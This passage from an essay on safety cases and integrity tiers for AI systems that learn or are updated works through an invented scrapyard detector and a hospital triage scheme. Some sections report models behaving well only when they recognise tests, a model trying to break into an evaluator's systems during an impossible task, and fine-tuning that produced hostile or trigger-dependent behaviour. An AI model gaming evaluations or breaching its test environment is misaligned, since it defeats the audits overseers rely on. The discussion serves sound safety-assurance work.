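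A reliable review requires more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so it has an interest in the question. Repeatable tests would address the main weakness of METR's assessment, because a second team with the same access could run them to see whether it got the same answer.

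## Where safety-case reasoning fails when a system learns

A safety case connects evidence to a claim through a chain of inferences, and many of those inferences hold only while the system stays the same. Take an invented company with ten scrapyards that shred old metal. Gas cylinders sometimes arrive among the scrap and can explode in the shredder. A camera above each conveyor belt feeds a detector, which stops the belt when it recognises a cylinder. The company's safety case might read:

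- **Claim:** The detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 cylinders.
- **Evidence:** In trials, the company sent 30,000 cylinders under the cameras, and the detector caught them all.

The evidence supports the claim only if:

1. the detector in use is the one that the company tested
2. the trials were independent of one another
3. the cylinders in the trials resembled those that will arrive
4. the company would have noticed a miss
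5. the detector behaves the same way in use as it did in the trials
6. after a change, engineers can work out which evidence to collect again

With a fixed model, the company can make a reasonable argument for all six conditions. Once the detector learns, the company is no longer using the version it tested, and most of the other conditions become harder to defend.

### Why the claim needs 30,000 trials

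The arithmetic for failure-free flight hours also works for separate trials. If the detector's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate that the trials don't rule out:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 that gives the same figure for the strict end of SIL 3, and 46,000 for 99% confidence. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the table gives 3 billion failure-free hours, the same as for a catastrophic aircraft failure. Running 1,000 machines day and night, that would take about 340 years.

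A different statistical method doesn't help much. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that if an assessor starts with almost no prior belief about a program and it runs for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. The assessor would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to expect an even chance of another billion. Strong prior belief can shorten the test, but the assessor must justify that belief.

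The detector also has to be far better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If it misses 1 cylinder in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss. If it misses 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

It is easy to overstate how independent the samples are. If each cylinder appears in 20 video frames, 30,000 frames show only 1,500 cylinders, and the bound is 1 in 500. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that a classifier's successive decisions may depend on one another, so independence is at best an approximation. They also found that records without enough detail about failures, such as whether each was a miss or a false alarm, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

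Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach. They argue that software doesn't wear out and that its chance of failing is not the same each time it runs. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and fail the next day. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give the usual reply that a program may respond to each input in a fixed way, but nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which would cause a failure, and probability describes that uncertainty. The reply works for a fixed detector with a stable supply of scrap, but it is much weaker for a system that learns in operation, because each input can alter how the system responds to the next.

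### What weekly updates do to the count

Suppose the ten scrapyards together receive 300 cylinders a day. A fixed detector would screen 30,000 in 100 days. If the company retrains it every week, each version screens only 2,100, and a week without errors supports an upper bound of only 1 in 700 on that version's error rate. As with proven-in-use hours, the company can't combine results from different weeks without justifying it.

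The company could instead test every version on 30,000 fresh cylinders before releasing it. This would be expensive, and it would give bad versions many chances to pass. A version that misses exactly 1 in 10,000 passes 5% of the time. If all 52 versions in a year were this bad, the chance that at least one passed would be 93%. If every version were instead ten times better than the claim requires, the company would still reject 13 or 14 of them.

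A cheaper method is to store images of 30,000 cylinders and run each new version on them overnight. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they thought doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the *oracle*, the method for deciding whether each answer is right. The company would also have to keep the stored images out of the training data, and the images would gradually stop resembling the scrap that arrives.

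### When old evidence can count for a new version

Discarding earlier evidence whenever a system changes seems wasteful, since most small changes do little harm. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, read IEC 61508 as accepting evidence from past operation only when the system and its operating conditions are identical, and they think it reasonable to call this too strict.

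The company also needs to assume that the new version is no worse than the old one. According to Bishop and colleagues, if it can demonstrate this, it can treat the old version's trials as trials of the new one, and any error will be on the cautious side.

But demonstrating it is hard. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. The only way they saw to gain confidence that a fix had introduced no new fault was to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure, and the company was trying to avoid that wait.

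Salako and colleagues let assessors express the assumption as a probability. A simplified version of their reasoning shows how doubt accumulates. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the first detector meets the claim, and 99% confident that each weekly update makes it no worse. After one update, the assessor can be at least 94% confident in the new version, because the two doubts add up to at most 6%. After 52 updates, that minimum falls to 43%, or about 56% if the doubts are independent.

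A longer record for the old system doesn't solve the problem. In the worst-case calculations by Salako and colleagues, more failure-free operation of the old system helps at first but eventually increases the amount of new testing required, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that the old system is nearly perfect and the new one is bad.

Retraining on missed cylinders may not make the detector better each time. Conventional software does tend to improve as engineers remove faults, though more and more slowly. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but this took a nearly 12-fold increase in total running time. Bishop and colleagues don't assume even this slow improvement for machine learning, and warn that repairs may just make the failure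 rate go up and down.

Bishop and colleagues also offer a way to justify a more modest claim, about accidents over a limited period instead of their long-term rate. If an assessor starts out 92% confident that a system has no dangerous fault, a period of accident-free operation supports 95% confidence that there will be no accident over the next five such periods. A one-day accident-free trial of each weekly release would support that confidence for the following five days. But most of this confidence comes from the initial 92%. Bishop and colleagues find such a figure plausible for a simple safety monitor, but not generally for the complex, learned control functions of a self-driving car. Much the same doubt would apply to a learned cylinder detector.

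### A change with no boundary

When engineers modify conventional software, they recheck the changed module and the modules it affects. A neural network can't be divided this way, because the same parameters help to recognise many different things.

The problem can appear even in a tiny model. Suppose the detector scores each object as 2 × roundness + 1 × shininess and stops the belt when the score is 2 or more.

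| Object | Roundness | Shininess | Old score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small camping canister | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 (missed) | 2.11 (caught) |
| Rusty propane cylinder | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 (caught) | 1.95 (missed) |

The company retrains the model to catch the canister, and the weights change from 2 and 1 to 1.7 and 1.4. The retrained model catches the canister but misses the rusty cylinder, although nobody intended to change how it treats rusty cylinders. An engineer could predict this with two weights, but with millions the company has to repeat all its tests, which reveal only the side effects that someone thought to look for.

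In large language models, the side effects of a change can appear in seemingly unrelated tasks. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security flaws but didn't mention them. On a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, and the effect disappeared when the training examples included a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code.

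An engineer who rechecked only programming tasks would have missed this. In another version of the experiment, the bad behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so even broad tests could have missed it. The training data were deliberately bad, and the results don't show how often ordinary updates have such effects. But they show that a developer can't assume a narrow update has only narrow consequences.

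### Learning from its own decisions

Like the recruitment software that learned from recruiters' choices, a system in use can change the data it learns from. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Lyft, which since 2021 has matched drivers with passengers using a system that learns in operation. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches that are possible next.

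In the scrapyards, the detector affects which cylinders the company knows about. Suppose 20,000 cylinders arrive and the detector misses 20. Workers happen to spot one of these, and the other 19 go through the shredder without exploding. The company records 1 miss in 19,981 known cylinders, so the detector appears to meet the claim, although its true miss rate is 1 in 1,000.

A fixed detector would produce the same misleading record, but learning can make the error grow. If the company adds everything the detector let through to the training data as harmless scrap, the next version learns from those 19 cylinders to ignore others like them. That version misses more, and its mistakes go into the following week's training data. As with the recruitment software, the company needs evidence from outside the loop to break it, such as hand searches of a random sample of loads.

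### Tests that a model recognises

Unlike a cylinder detector, a frontier AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 30,000 tests, it would fail to recognise about 300. The developer should expect only 0.3 dangerous actions in those 300, and has a 74% chance of seeing none. If there were none, the developer would report a rate below 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. Only the 300 unrecognised tests are evidence of how the model behaves in real tasks, and they support a bound of 1 in 100.

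Frontier models have shown signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes audits a weaker check on them. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. If a model behaves well only in audits, the developer has to rely on monitoring and incident investigation, which can reveal a problem only after deployment.

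A model can also distort a test by cheating. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases.

A safety case can at least state the assumption that a model behaves in evaluations as it does in use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this a separate claim. Every update puts the claim back in doubt, because a new version may recognise tests more easily. If developers train a model on the failures they find in tests, it may also learn to behave well only in situations that look like tests.

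### Why freezing the model isn't enough

The company could avoid most of these problems by never retraining the detector, but the scrap would still change. Suppose a new type of plastic-coated cylinder grows to 5% of arrivals, and the detector misses 10% of them. The overall miss rate would be at least 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 200, even though the detector's parameters had not changed. Conventional software has the same weakness. Daniels and Tudor cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4 under different flight conditions.

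Behdin and colleagues conclude that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They argue that no finite period of training can prepare a model for everything it will meet, and that periodic retraining only delays the problem. Their examples include Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and repeats a cycle of release and data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours. After one such update, the tool made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

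Their argument covers systems that receive continual feedback on their performance. A programmer who rejects a poor suggestion gives that feedback within seconds and loses little. The scrapyard detector seldom receives any because most misses go unnoticed, and the clearest feedback is an explosion. The argument is therefore strong evidence that fixed models go out of date, but it gives little support for letting a safety function update itself without a check.

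Old evidence keeps some value if the new conditions are probably no harder than the old ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, modelled a self-driving car that had driven through autumn and winter and was about to start driving in spring and summer. An assessor who was 90% confident that the new season was no more dangerous could count 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios as about 120 summer ones. The winter scenarios lose most of their value even though the software stays the same, and the calculation doesn't yet cover software updates. For the plastic-coated cylinders, the company would have no reason to assume that conditions were no worse.

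General-purpose models make this problem harder because nobody has defined the conditions they will operate in, so testers can't choose a representative sample of uses. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that evaluating such a model's safety is intractable without a defined operating domain, because the model has so many possible uses.

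### Objections to any safety case

Some well-known criticisms of safety cases have nothing to do with learning. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official investigation, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Many of those involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after some 30 years of flying.

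Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees confirmation bias as a more general problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could be dangerous.

Abandoning safety cases wouldn't remove this danger, because an engineer who believes that an aircraft is safe can fill in a checklist just as carelessly. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the method but calling the documents "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to use. The alternatives also lack proof. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the practices recommended in standards such as IEC 61508 work, and no agreement on what can be concluded about a system that follows them at a given safety integrity level (SIL). Reviewers can counter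 the bias by arguing against the safety case, as those who examined Google DeepMind's did.

Another objection is that even a careful assessment may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. In a workshop presentation, Strigini (2025) showed how much a small doubt matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the chance of an accident per mission is 1 in 10 million, but thinks it could be 1 in 100 if the safety case is wrong. The overall chance is

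0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or about 1 in 1,000. The 10% doubt accounts for nearly all of it.

Strigini answers that safe operation under strict monitoring will gradually reduce the doubt, and that assessors should also prepare weaker back-up claims that would hold even if the main one failed. Frequent updates make the first remedy less effective, because after each update the earlier safe operation may no longer count as evidence. The objection applies to every system, but it is therefore more serious for systems that learn.

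### Keeping the case up to date

A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that a developer keeps revising as new evidence arrives. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose linking its claims to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system. Clymer and colleagues describe how this might work for an AI assistant whose safeguards the developer updates every 24 hours. Testers keep trying to get past the safeguards after release. The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead and commits to correcting any rise within that month, before the risk crosses a set limit. The developer is then claiming that it will react in time, and this claim can remain true through many updates.

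Whether a developer can react in time depends on how quickly the measurements reveal a problem. Suppose the scrapyard company somehow learns of every miss and raises an alarm whenever there are two or more in a week. At the permitted miss rate, it would have about one false alarm a year.

| True miss rate | Expected misses in a week | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 0.21 | 2% |
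| 1 in 5,000 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 | 62% |

The alarm would probably detect a version at ten times the limit before the next update replaced it, but not one at twice the limit. It would also go off only after cylinders had reached the shredder.

Newer methods are designed to extract more from the same data. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a machine-learning component's chance of failure separately for each kind of situation and updates confidence as evidence accumulates. This could show, for instance, that the detector fails more often on wet scrap, which an overall average would hide. But it also leaves less evidence for each estimate. If the 30,000 trials covered ten situations equally, each would have only 3,000, enough for a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of failure.

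A dynamic case also depends on the developer knowing that something has changed, but Lee and colleagues warn that an outside supplier may update a model without notice.

### Searching for defeaters

Assurance 2.0, the method that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used, deals more directly with confirmation bias. Salako and Muhammad summarise it as a call for more rigorous and continuous assurance that treats *defeaters* explicitly. A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might be wrong. For the detector, the list might include:

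- The trials contained no rusty cylinders.
- Some of the stored test images also appear in the training data.
- Workers labelled the test images after seeing the detector's answers.

The company has to refute each defeater with evidence or narrow the claim. A written list of defeaters is especially useful for a system that learns, because it shows which ones an update could revive. Software can check for test images in the training data before every release, but people have to decide whether a new version has created a defeater that isn't on the list. The review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months, which is too much work to repeat every week. The search for defeaters also couldn't have found the side effects of training on insecure code unless someone had suspected them.

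### Assuring the updates instead of each version

The company could also argue that its update process rarely releases a bad version. The predetermined change plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices rely on this kind of argument.

Stored tests are good at catching large errors. A version that misses 1 in 5,000 cylinders of the kinds shown in the 30,000 stored images has only a 1 in 400 chance of passing without a miss. The company can check the tests by submitting deliberately damaged versions and confirming that they are rejected. It can also keep the current version whenever a new one fails, so wrongly rejecting an update does little harm unless the scrap is changing quickly.

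Dangers that the images don't represent are more difficult, and here the company has to rely on the process's record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much a perfect record is worth. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a process, and it then succeeds *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

After a year of good weekly updates, the formula puts the chance that the next update is good at 53/54, or about 98%. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 good updates in a row, or about 19 years. Even this is generous, because the formula assumes that each update is like the last and that the company can tell which ones were good. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. Weekly retraining with the same method and data sources probably fits the formula better than a series of different projects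 does, but a new network design or image supplier would make the past record weaker evidence.

The argument works best for a release-updated model, because the company can stop a bad version before anyone uses it. The company can often treat a system that learns in operation the same way, by letting a copy learn in the background and deploying it only after it passes the tests. If the detector had to learn on the live belt, the company would need run-time assurance, with a second device, such as an X-ray scanner, to find the cylinders that the camera misses.

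## What the cases share and how their tiers could apply to AI

The table compares the main regimes. For high-risk AI in the EU, it shows rules that start to apply in December 2027.

| Case | What sets the tier | What binds | What a developer may replace, with reasons | Who checks | What a change triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plants | Consequence of losing a safety function, and how likely the plant is to need it | Licence conditions | Measures in ONR's principles | The operator's reviewers and safety committee, then ONR | A review that depends on safety significance, sometimes with ONR's consent |
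| Industrial control (IEC 61508) | How much the function has to reduce the risk | Mandatory techniques and an independent assessment, if the developer claims conformity | Highly recommended techniques | An independent person at SIL 1, up to an independent organisation at SIL 4 | Impact analysis and rechecks |
| Aircraft software (DO-178C) | Severity of the worst failure | Airworthiness law, and the standard's objectives once an applicant adopts it | The whole standard, if the regulator accepts another method | Independent colleagues, with audits by the regulator | Assurance of the new version before installation |
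| Adaptive flight control with run-time assurance | The aircraft's safety assessment | Whatever the regulator agrees for the project | Full assurance of the learned controller | The regulator | Nothing, while the proof for the monitor and backup still holds |
| US medical devices | Risk to patients | Statute, regulations and any authorised change plan | Recommendations in FDA guidance | The FDA before sale, then the manufacturer for planned updates | Often a new submission, unless the plan covers the change |
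| Driverless vehicles (UL 4600) | No tiers of its own | Mandatory prompts, if the developer claims conformity | Highly recommended prompts, and required ones that cannot apply | The developer's experts and an independent assessor, who may be an employee | Analysis of the effect on the safety case |
| High-risk AI in the EU | A listed use, or a safety role in a product | Goals set in law | Harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body | A new assessment, if the change is substantial and unplanned |
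| Frontier AI | Computing used in training, or capabilities | EU and state law, including the developer's own framework in California | The EU code of practice | Mostly the developer | A new or updated model report |

In most of these regimes, the possible harm determines the tier. The exceptions are UL 4600, which has no tiers, and frontier AI laws, which mostly base tiers on computing power. The AI Act considers harm but has only one high-risk tier.

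Most of the binding rules require an outcome, such as an adequate safety case, or a process, such as an independent assessment, rather than a specific technique. IEC 61508 is an exception because it makes some techniques mandatory. More often, a technique becomes binding because a developer has promised to use it. For example, a medical device maker must run the tests in its authorised change plan, and a large AI developer in California must follow its published framework.

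In the older engineering regimes, reviewers generally have to be more independent at higher tiers. Most newer AI rules don't require this. Providers of recruitment software assess their own products, and frontier developers do most of their own testing. Trained models seem to need more independent review than conventional code, because they are harder to inspect. The EU's Machinery Regulation is an exception, since it requires a notified body to assess self-evolving safety components.

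Regulators and assessors nearly always approve a particular version of a system. The main exceptions are change plans, which cover future versions, and run-time assurance, which doesn't depend on the version of the controller.

### Should AI functions have integrity levels?

Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argue that safety integrity levels (SILs) should apply to systems that use AI. A hazard analysis treats a control system as a black box, so the level depends on what happens when the system fails, not on what is inside it. A robot that gives patients medicine needs a SIL whether or not it uses AI. They say an assistance system normally doesn't need one if a person can always override it.

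What AI changes is how a developer meets the level. Safety standards treat software errors as design faults that careful work can reduce to an acceptable level. A trained model will make some errors even if its developers did everything they intended, so Braband and Schäbe give it a share of the function's failure budget. At SIL 1, a function may fail at most once in 10 demands. In their example, half of this budget covers hardware and half covers a simple classifier that sorts objects by one measurement. The classifier's half has to cover its rate of dangerous errors, α, and the chance γ that each of two estimates behind that rate is too optimistic:

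α + 2γ = 0.05, for example 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125.

At SIL 4, the whole budget would be at most 0.0001. Braband and Schäbe admit that even this tiny example needed complex mathematics, and that more flexible models are harder to analyse. Where the analysis is too difficult, they propose using a simple conventional system, built to the required SIL, to check the AI's decisions and block dangerous ones.

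The German ExamAI project, by contrast, concluded that technique lists based on SILs hardly work for machine learning, as Rasmus Adler and Michael Klaes argue in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*.

If a committee listed techniques for neural networks at SIL 3, they should be as effective as those for conventional software at SIL 3. Nobody could check this, because the standards don't specify how effective the conventional techniques are. Their numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults. Applying the targets to AI anyway would rule out most models at the top level. SIL 4 allows between 1 failure in 10,000 demands and 1 in 100,000. In 2022, Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, though newer models may do better.

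*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison for railways, where SIL 4 means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, not the rate of dangerous failures. A camera model that is 99% accurate and checks one image a second makes 36 errors an hour, but most may be harmless or disappear in the next image. An engineer has to work out which errors lead to a collision before comparing the model with a SIL.

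Adler and Klaes would replace the lists with an assurance case. The developer first shows that conventional software couldn't reasonably do the job, then limits the damage a wrong answer can do, and finally argues that the chance of each critical failure is both as low as reasonably practicable and below a target. The obvious source for that target is the risk assessment that already produces a SIL. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because both can accept levels that set how reliable a function must be, and the ExamAI objection is mainly to fixed lists of techniques for achieving that reliability.

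Experts at an ExamAI workshop worried that two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same assurance case, and that suppliers would have to reveal trade secrets.

### Combining levels with assurance cases

Several recent proposals keep the levels and use an argument to show that a model meets them. Carmakers can already do this with ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) is a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge. It explains that developers break down the vehicle's safety requirements as ISO 26262 prescribes and then assign specific requirements to the AI system.

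According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 covers AI that developers can assure by existing methods (Class I in TR 5469). It also covers AI that needs extra methods (Class II), but only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. If no adequate methods are known (Class III), a SIL can apply only to the hardware that runs the AI. IEC (2025) kept the guide to selecting techniques as a binding annex in its draft of the software part, so the lists will probably remain for conventional code.

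Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. TS 22440 may not be ready by then. It was still a draft in October, when *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) described a way to use AI near a safety function without waiting for TS 22440.

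Flehmig and colleagues describe an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen would spread while a ship refuels. Operators can act early on the forecast, but a separate conventional controller shuts down refuelling if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The paper therefore classifies the AI as usage level D, which allows it to keep learning. This classification is sound as long as nobody counts the operators' early action when calculating how reliable the shutdown has to be. If the owner did count it, and accepted a less reliable shutdown system, a falsely reassuring forecast could contribute to an explosion.

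For frontier AI, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that no standard sets how much assurance is enough, so developers decide for themselves. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see companies' own capability levels as a possible equivalent of SILs, but note that industry standards usually support SILs and want similar standards for use within frontier safety cases. They also criticise current cases for relying on tests just before release, whereas an aircraft's safety depends on engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on testing.

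*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes graded levels of trustworthiness for AI systems that act in the physical world. For systems that change, it adds a requirement that each assurance case state which changes or observations mean the developer must restrict the system or validate it again.

### Setting a tier for a model with no single use

A general-purpose model might summarise recipes in one product and rank hospital patients in another. Under IEC 61508's rule for shared software, the model would need the highest level that any of its uses requires, so the recipe service would pay for the level of assurance that the hospital use requires.

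Khlaaf would assess each use separately. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. The company that builds the hospital product would define its users, patients and interface and then rate the hazards within those limits.

Even a defined operating domain can be hard to cover. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking the data in each. If ten facts about a patient can each fall into three ranges, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 boxes, and many will contain no test cases.

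Assessing each use separately also misses dangers that don't depend on the intended use. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that general-purpose models can pose threats through their capabilities alone. A model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even in the recipe service, unless the safeguards work. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends setting minimum thresholds for approving deployment and, often, devoting more resources to assessing these models than to assessing less capable ones.

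The usual calculation of risk multiplies probability by severity, which doesn't work for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. The risk would then be infinite too, so every such model would be in the top tier. They suggest the British test of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which lets an operator stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. But no cost is excessive compared with an infinite loss, so someone would first have to set a maximum severity or decide what probability is acceptable.

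A workable system probably needs separate tiers for the model and for each product. The developer and outside evaluators would set the model's tier from its tested capabilities, while the product's tier would depend on its use. A hospital supplier could rely on the developer's evidence about weapons risks, but would need its own evidence about risks to patients. The supplier would also need notice before the developer changed the model.

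### An illustration: hospital triage at three tiers

The regime below is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. It applies to a model that reads patients' symptoms and vital signs when they arrive at an emergency department, and gives each an urgency score. The main hazard is a low score for someone who needs immediate treatment. The tier depends on how the hospital uses the score:

- **Tier 1, second opinion:** A nurse examines every patient and records a rating before seeing the score. The model can only suggest a more urgent rating, so an error wastes a few minutes.
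- **Tier 2, queue order:** Patients who score above a threshold see a nurse first, and everyone else does within 15 minutes. An error could make someone's condition worse.
- **Tier 3, discharge:** The model sends low-scoring patients home without a nurse seeing them. An error could kill.

Models that change must meet the requirements for fixed models as well as their own. Tiers 2 and 3 keep the logging and version records from tier 1. Developers may omit an advisory control if they give written reasons.

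**Tier 1**

| Mode of change | Mandatory controls | Advisory controls | Evidence | Reviewer | Approval ends if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ordinary software stops the model from lowering a nurse's rating; the hospital logs scores and model versions | Test each age group separately | Results for 1,000 past patients | Someone who did not build the model | The hospital uses it for another purpose or group of patients |
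| Release-updated | The developer repeats the test for every release | Keep the previous release ready | Each release is about as good as the original | Someone who did not build the release | A release goes into use without passing |
| Learns in operation | Software repeats the test every night and restores the last good version after a failure | Have doctors rate a random sample of patients without seeing the scores | Nightly results, and trials of the restore function | Someone who built neither the model nor the nightly test | The restore function fails |

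**Tier 2**

| Mode of change | Mandatory controls | Advisory controls | Evidence | Reviewer | Approval ends if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A safety case with a stated operating domain; a simple alarm for dangerous vital signs that overrides the score | Test each age group separately | 3,000 past emergencies, none missed by both the model and the alarm | An independent department | Missed emergencies or waiting times exceed set limits |
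| Release-updated | The reviewer approves a change plan before the first update | Use new test cases for each release | Each release meets the plan's criteria against the original and current versions | An independent department, which also audits some releases | A release departs from the plan |
| Learns in operation | Only the threshold adapts, between two fixed limits | Warn staff when it nears a limit | The full test at both limits | An independent organisation, because the design is novel | The threshold leaves its limits |

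**Tier 3**

| Mode of change | Mandatory controls | Advisory controls | Evidence | Reviewer | Approval ends if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The tier 2 safety case and alarm; a regulator's approval; a trial in which nurses still see everyone | Add a second model trained on different data | 30,000 past emergencies, none missed by both the model and the alarm | An independent organisation that the developer does not pay | An investigation disproves a claim in the safety case |
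| Release-updated | The regulator consents to each release | Release no more than twice a year | The full test on new cases | The same organisation reviews every release | A release goes into use without consent |
| Learns in operation | Learning stays off in the live model; a copy may learn separately and become a release | Compare the copy's scores with the live model's | None is enough for live learning; the copy needs the evidence for a release | The same organisation confirms that learning is off | Any live parameter changes |

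Testing is manageable in tier 2 because only the threshold can adapt. Raising the threshold can only increase the number of emergencies the model misses, so a test at the highest permitted setting also covers every lower one. The lowest setting risks sending too many patients to the front of the queue.

The numbers are invented, but most of the rules come from the cases:

| Rule | Where it comes from |
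|---|---|
| Ordinary software or an alarm that overrides the model | Run-time assurance for aircraft |
| Logs and version records | The EU AI Act and DO-178C |
| Written reasons for leaving out a control, and more independent reviewers at higher tiers | IEC 61508 |
| Tests by patient group, comparison with the original, return to an earlier version, new test data and change plans | The FDA's guidance on medical devices |
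| A safety case with an operating domain and limits that trigger action | UL 4600 |
| Ratings from outside the learning loop | The AI Act's rule on feedback loops |
| One setting that adapts between tested limits | NASA's Space Launch System |
| A trial with the old safeguards still in place | Gradual testing of NASA's learning F-15 |
| A second, different model | Redundant sensors in driverless vehicles |
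| A regulator's consent to changes | British nuclear licensing |
| No live learning in tier 3 | TR 5469 and the draft aviation standard ED-324 |
| A reviewer whom the developer does not pay | The higher AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier audits |

### Cost and scarce assessors

Tier 3 would require a lot of test data. If a busy department sees 1,000 real emergencies a year, it would need 30 years to collect the test cases for one release. Thirty similar hospitals could collect enough cases together in a year, but that would still allow only one release a year if each were tested on entirely new data.

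Reviewers are also scarce. Adler and Klaes say that people with a strong background in both safety and data science are extremely rare. Suppose each tier 3 review takes four person-months, about as much as the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took. If 30 hospitals each commissioned their own review of two releases a year, they would need 20 full-time reviewers for a single product. One shared review of each release, plus a week of local checks at every hospital, would need about two reviewers. This saves effort only if a week is long enough to find what is different about each hospital.

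*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) accepts that certification may need measurement infrastructure that organisations don't yet have, but does not treat this as a decisive objection. In the triage regime, the objection is a good reason to keep tier 3 rare and its releases infrequent. It matters much less in tier 1, where a colleague can do the review.

A shortage of reviewers could also lead hospitals to accept unfinished reviews. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rating scheme that would prevent this. If assessors have to leave even one part of a system unrated because they don't have enough access, the whole system gets the lowest of four ratings.

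### Arguing for a lower tier

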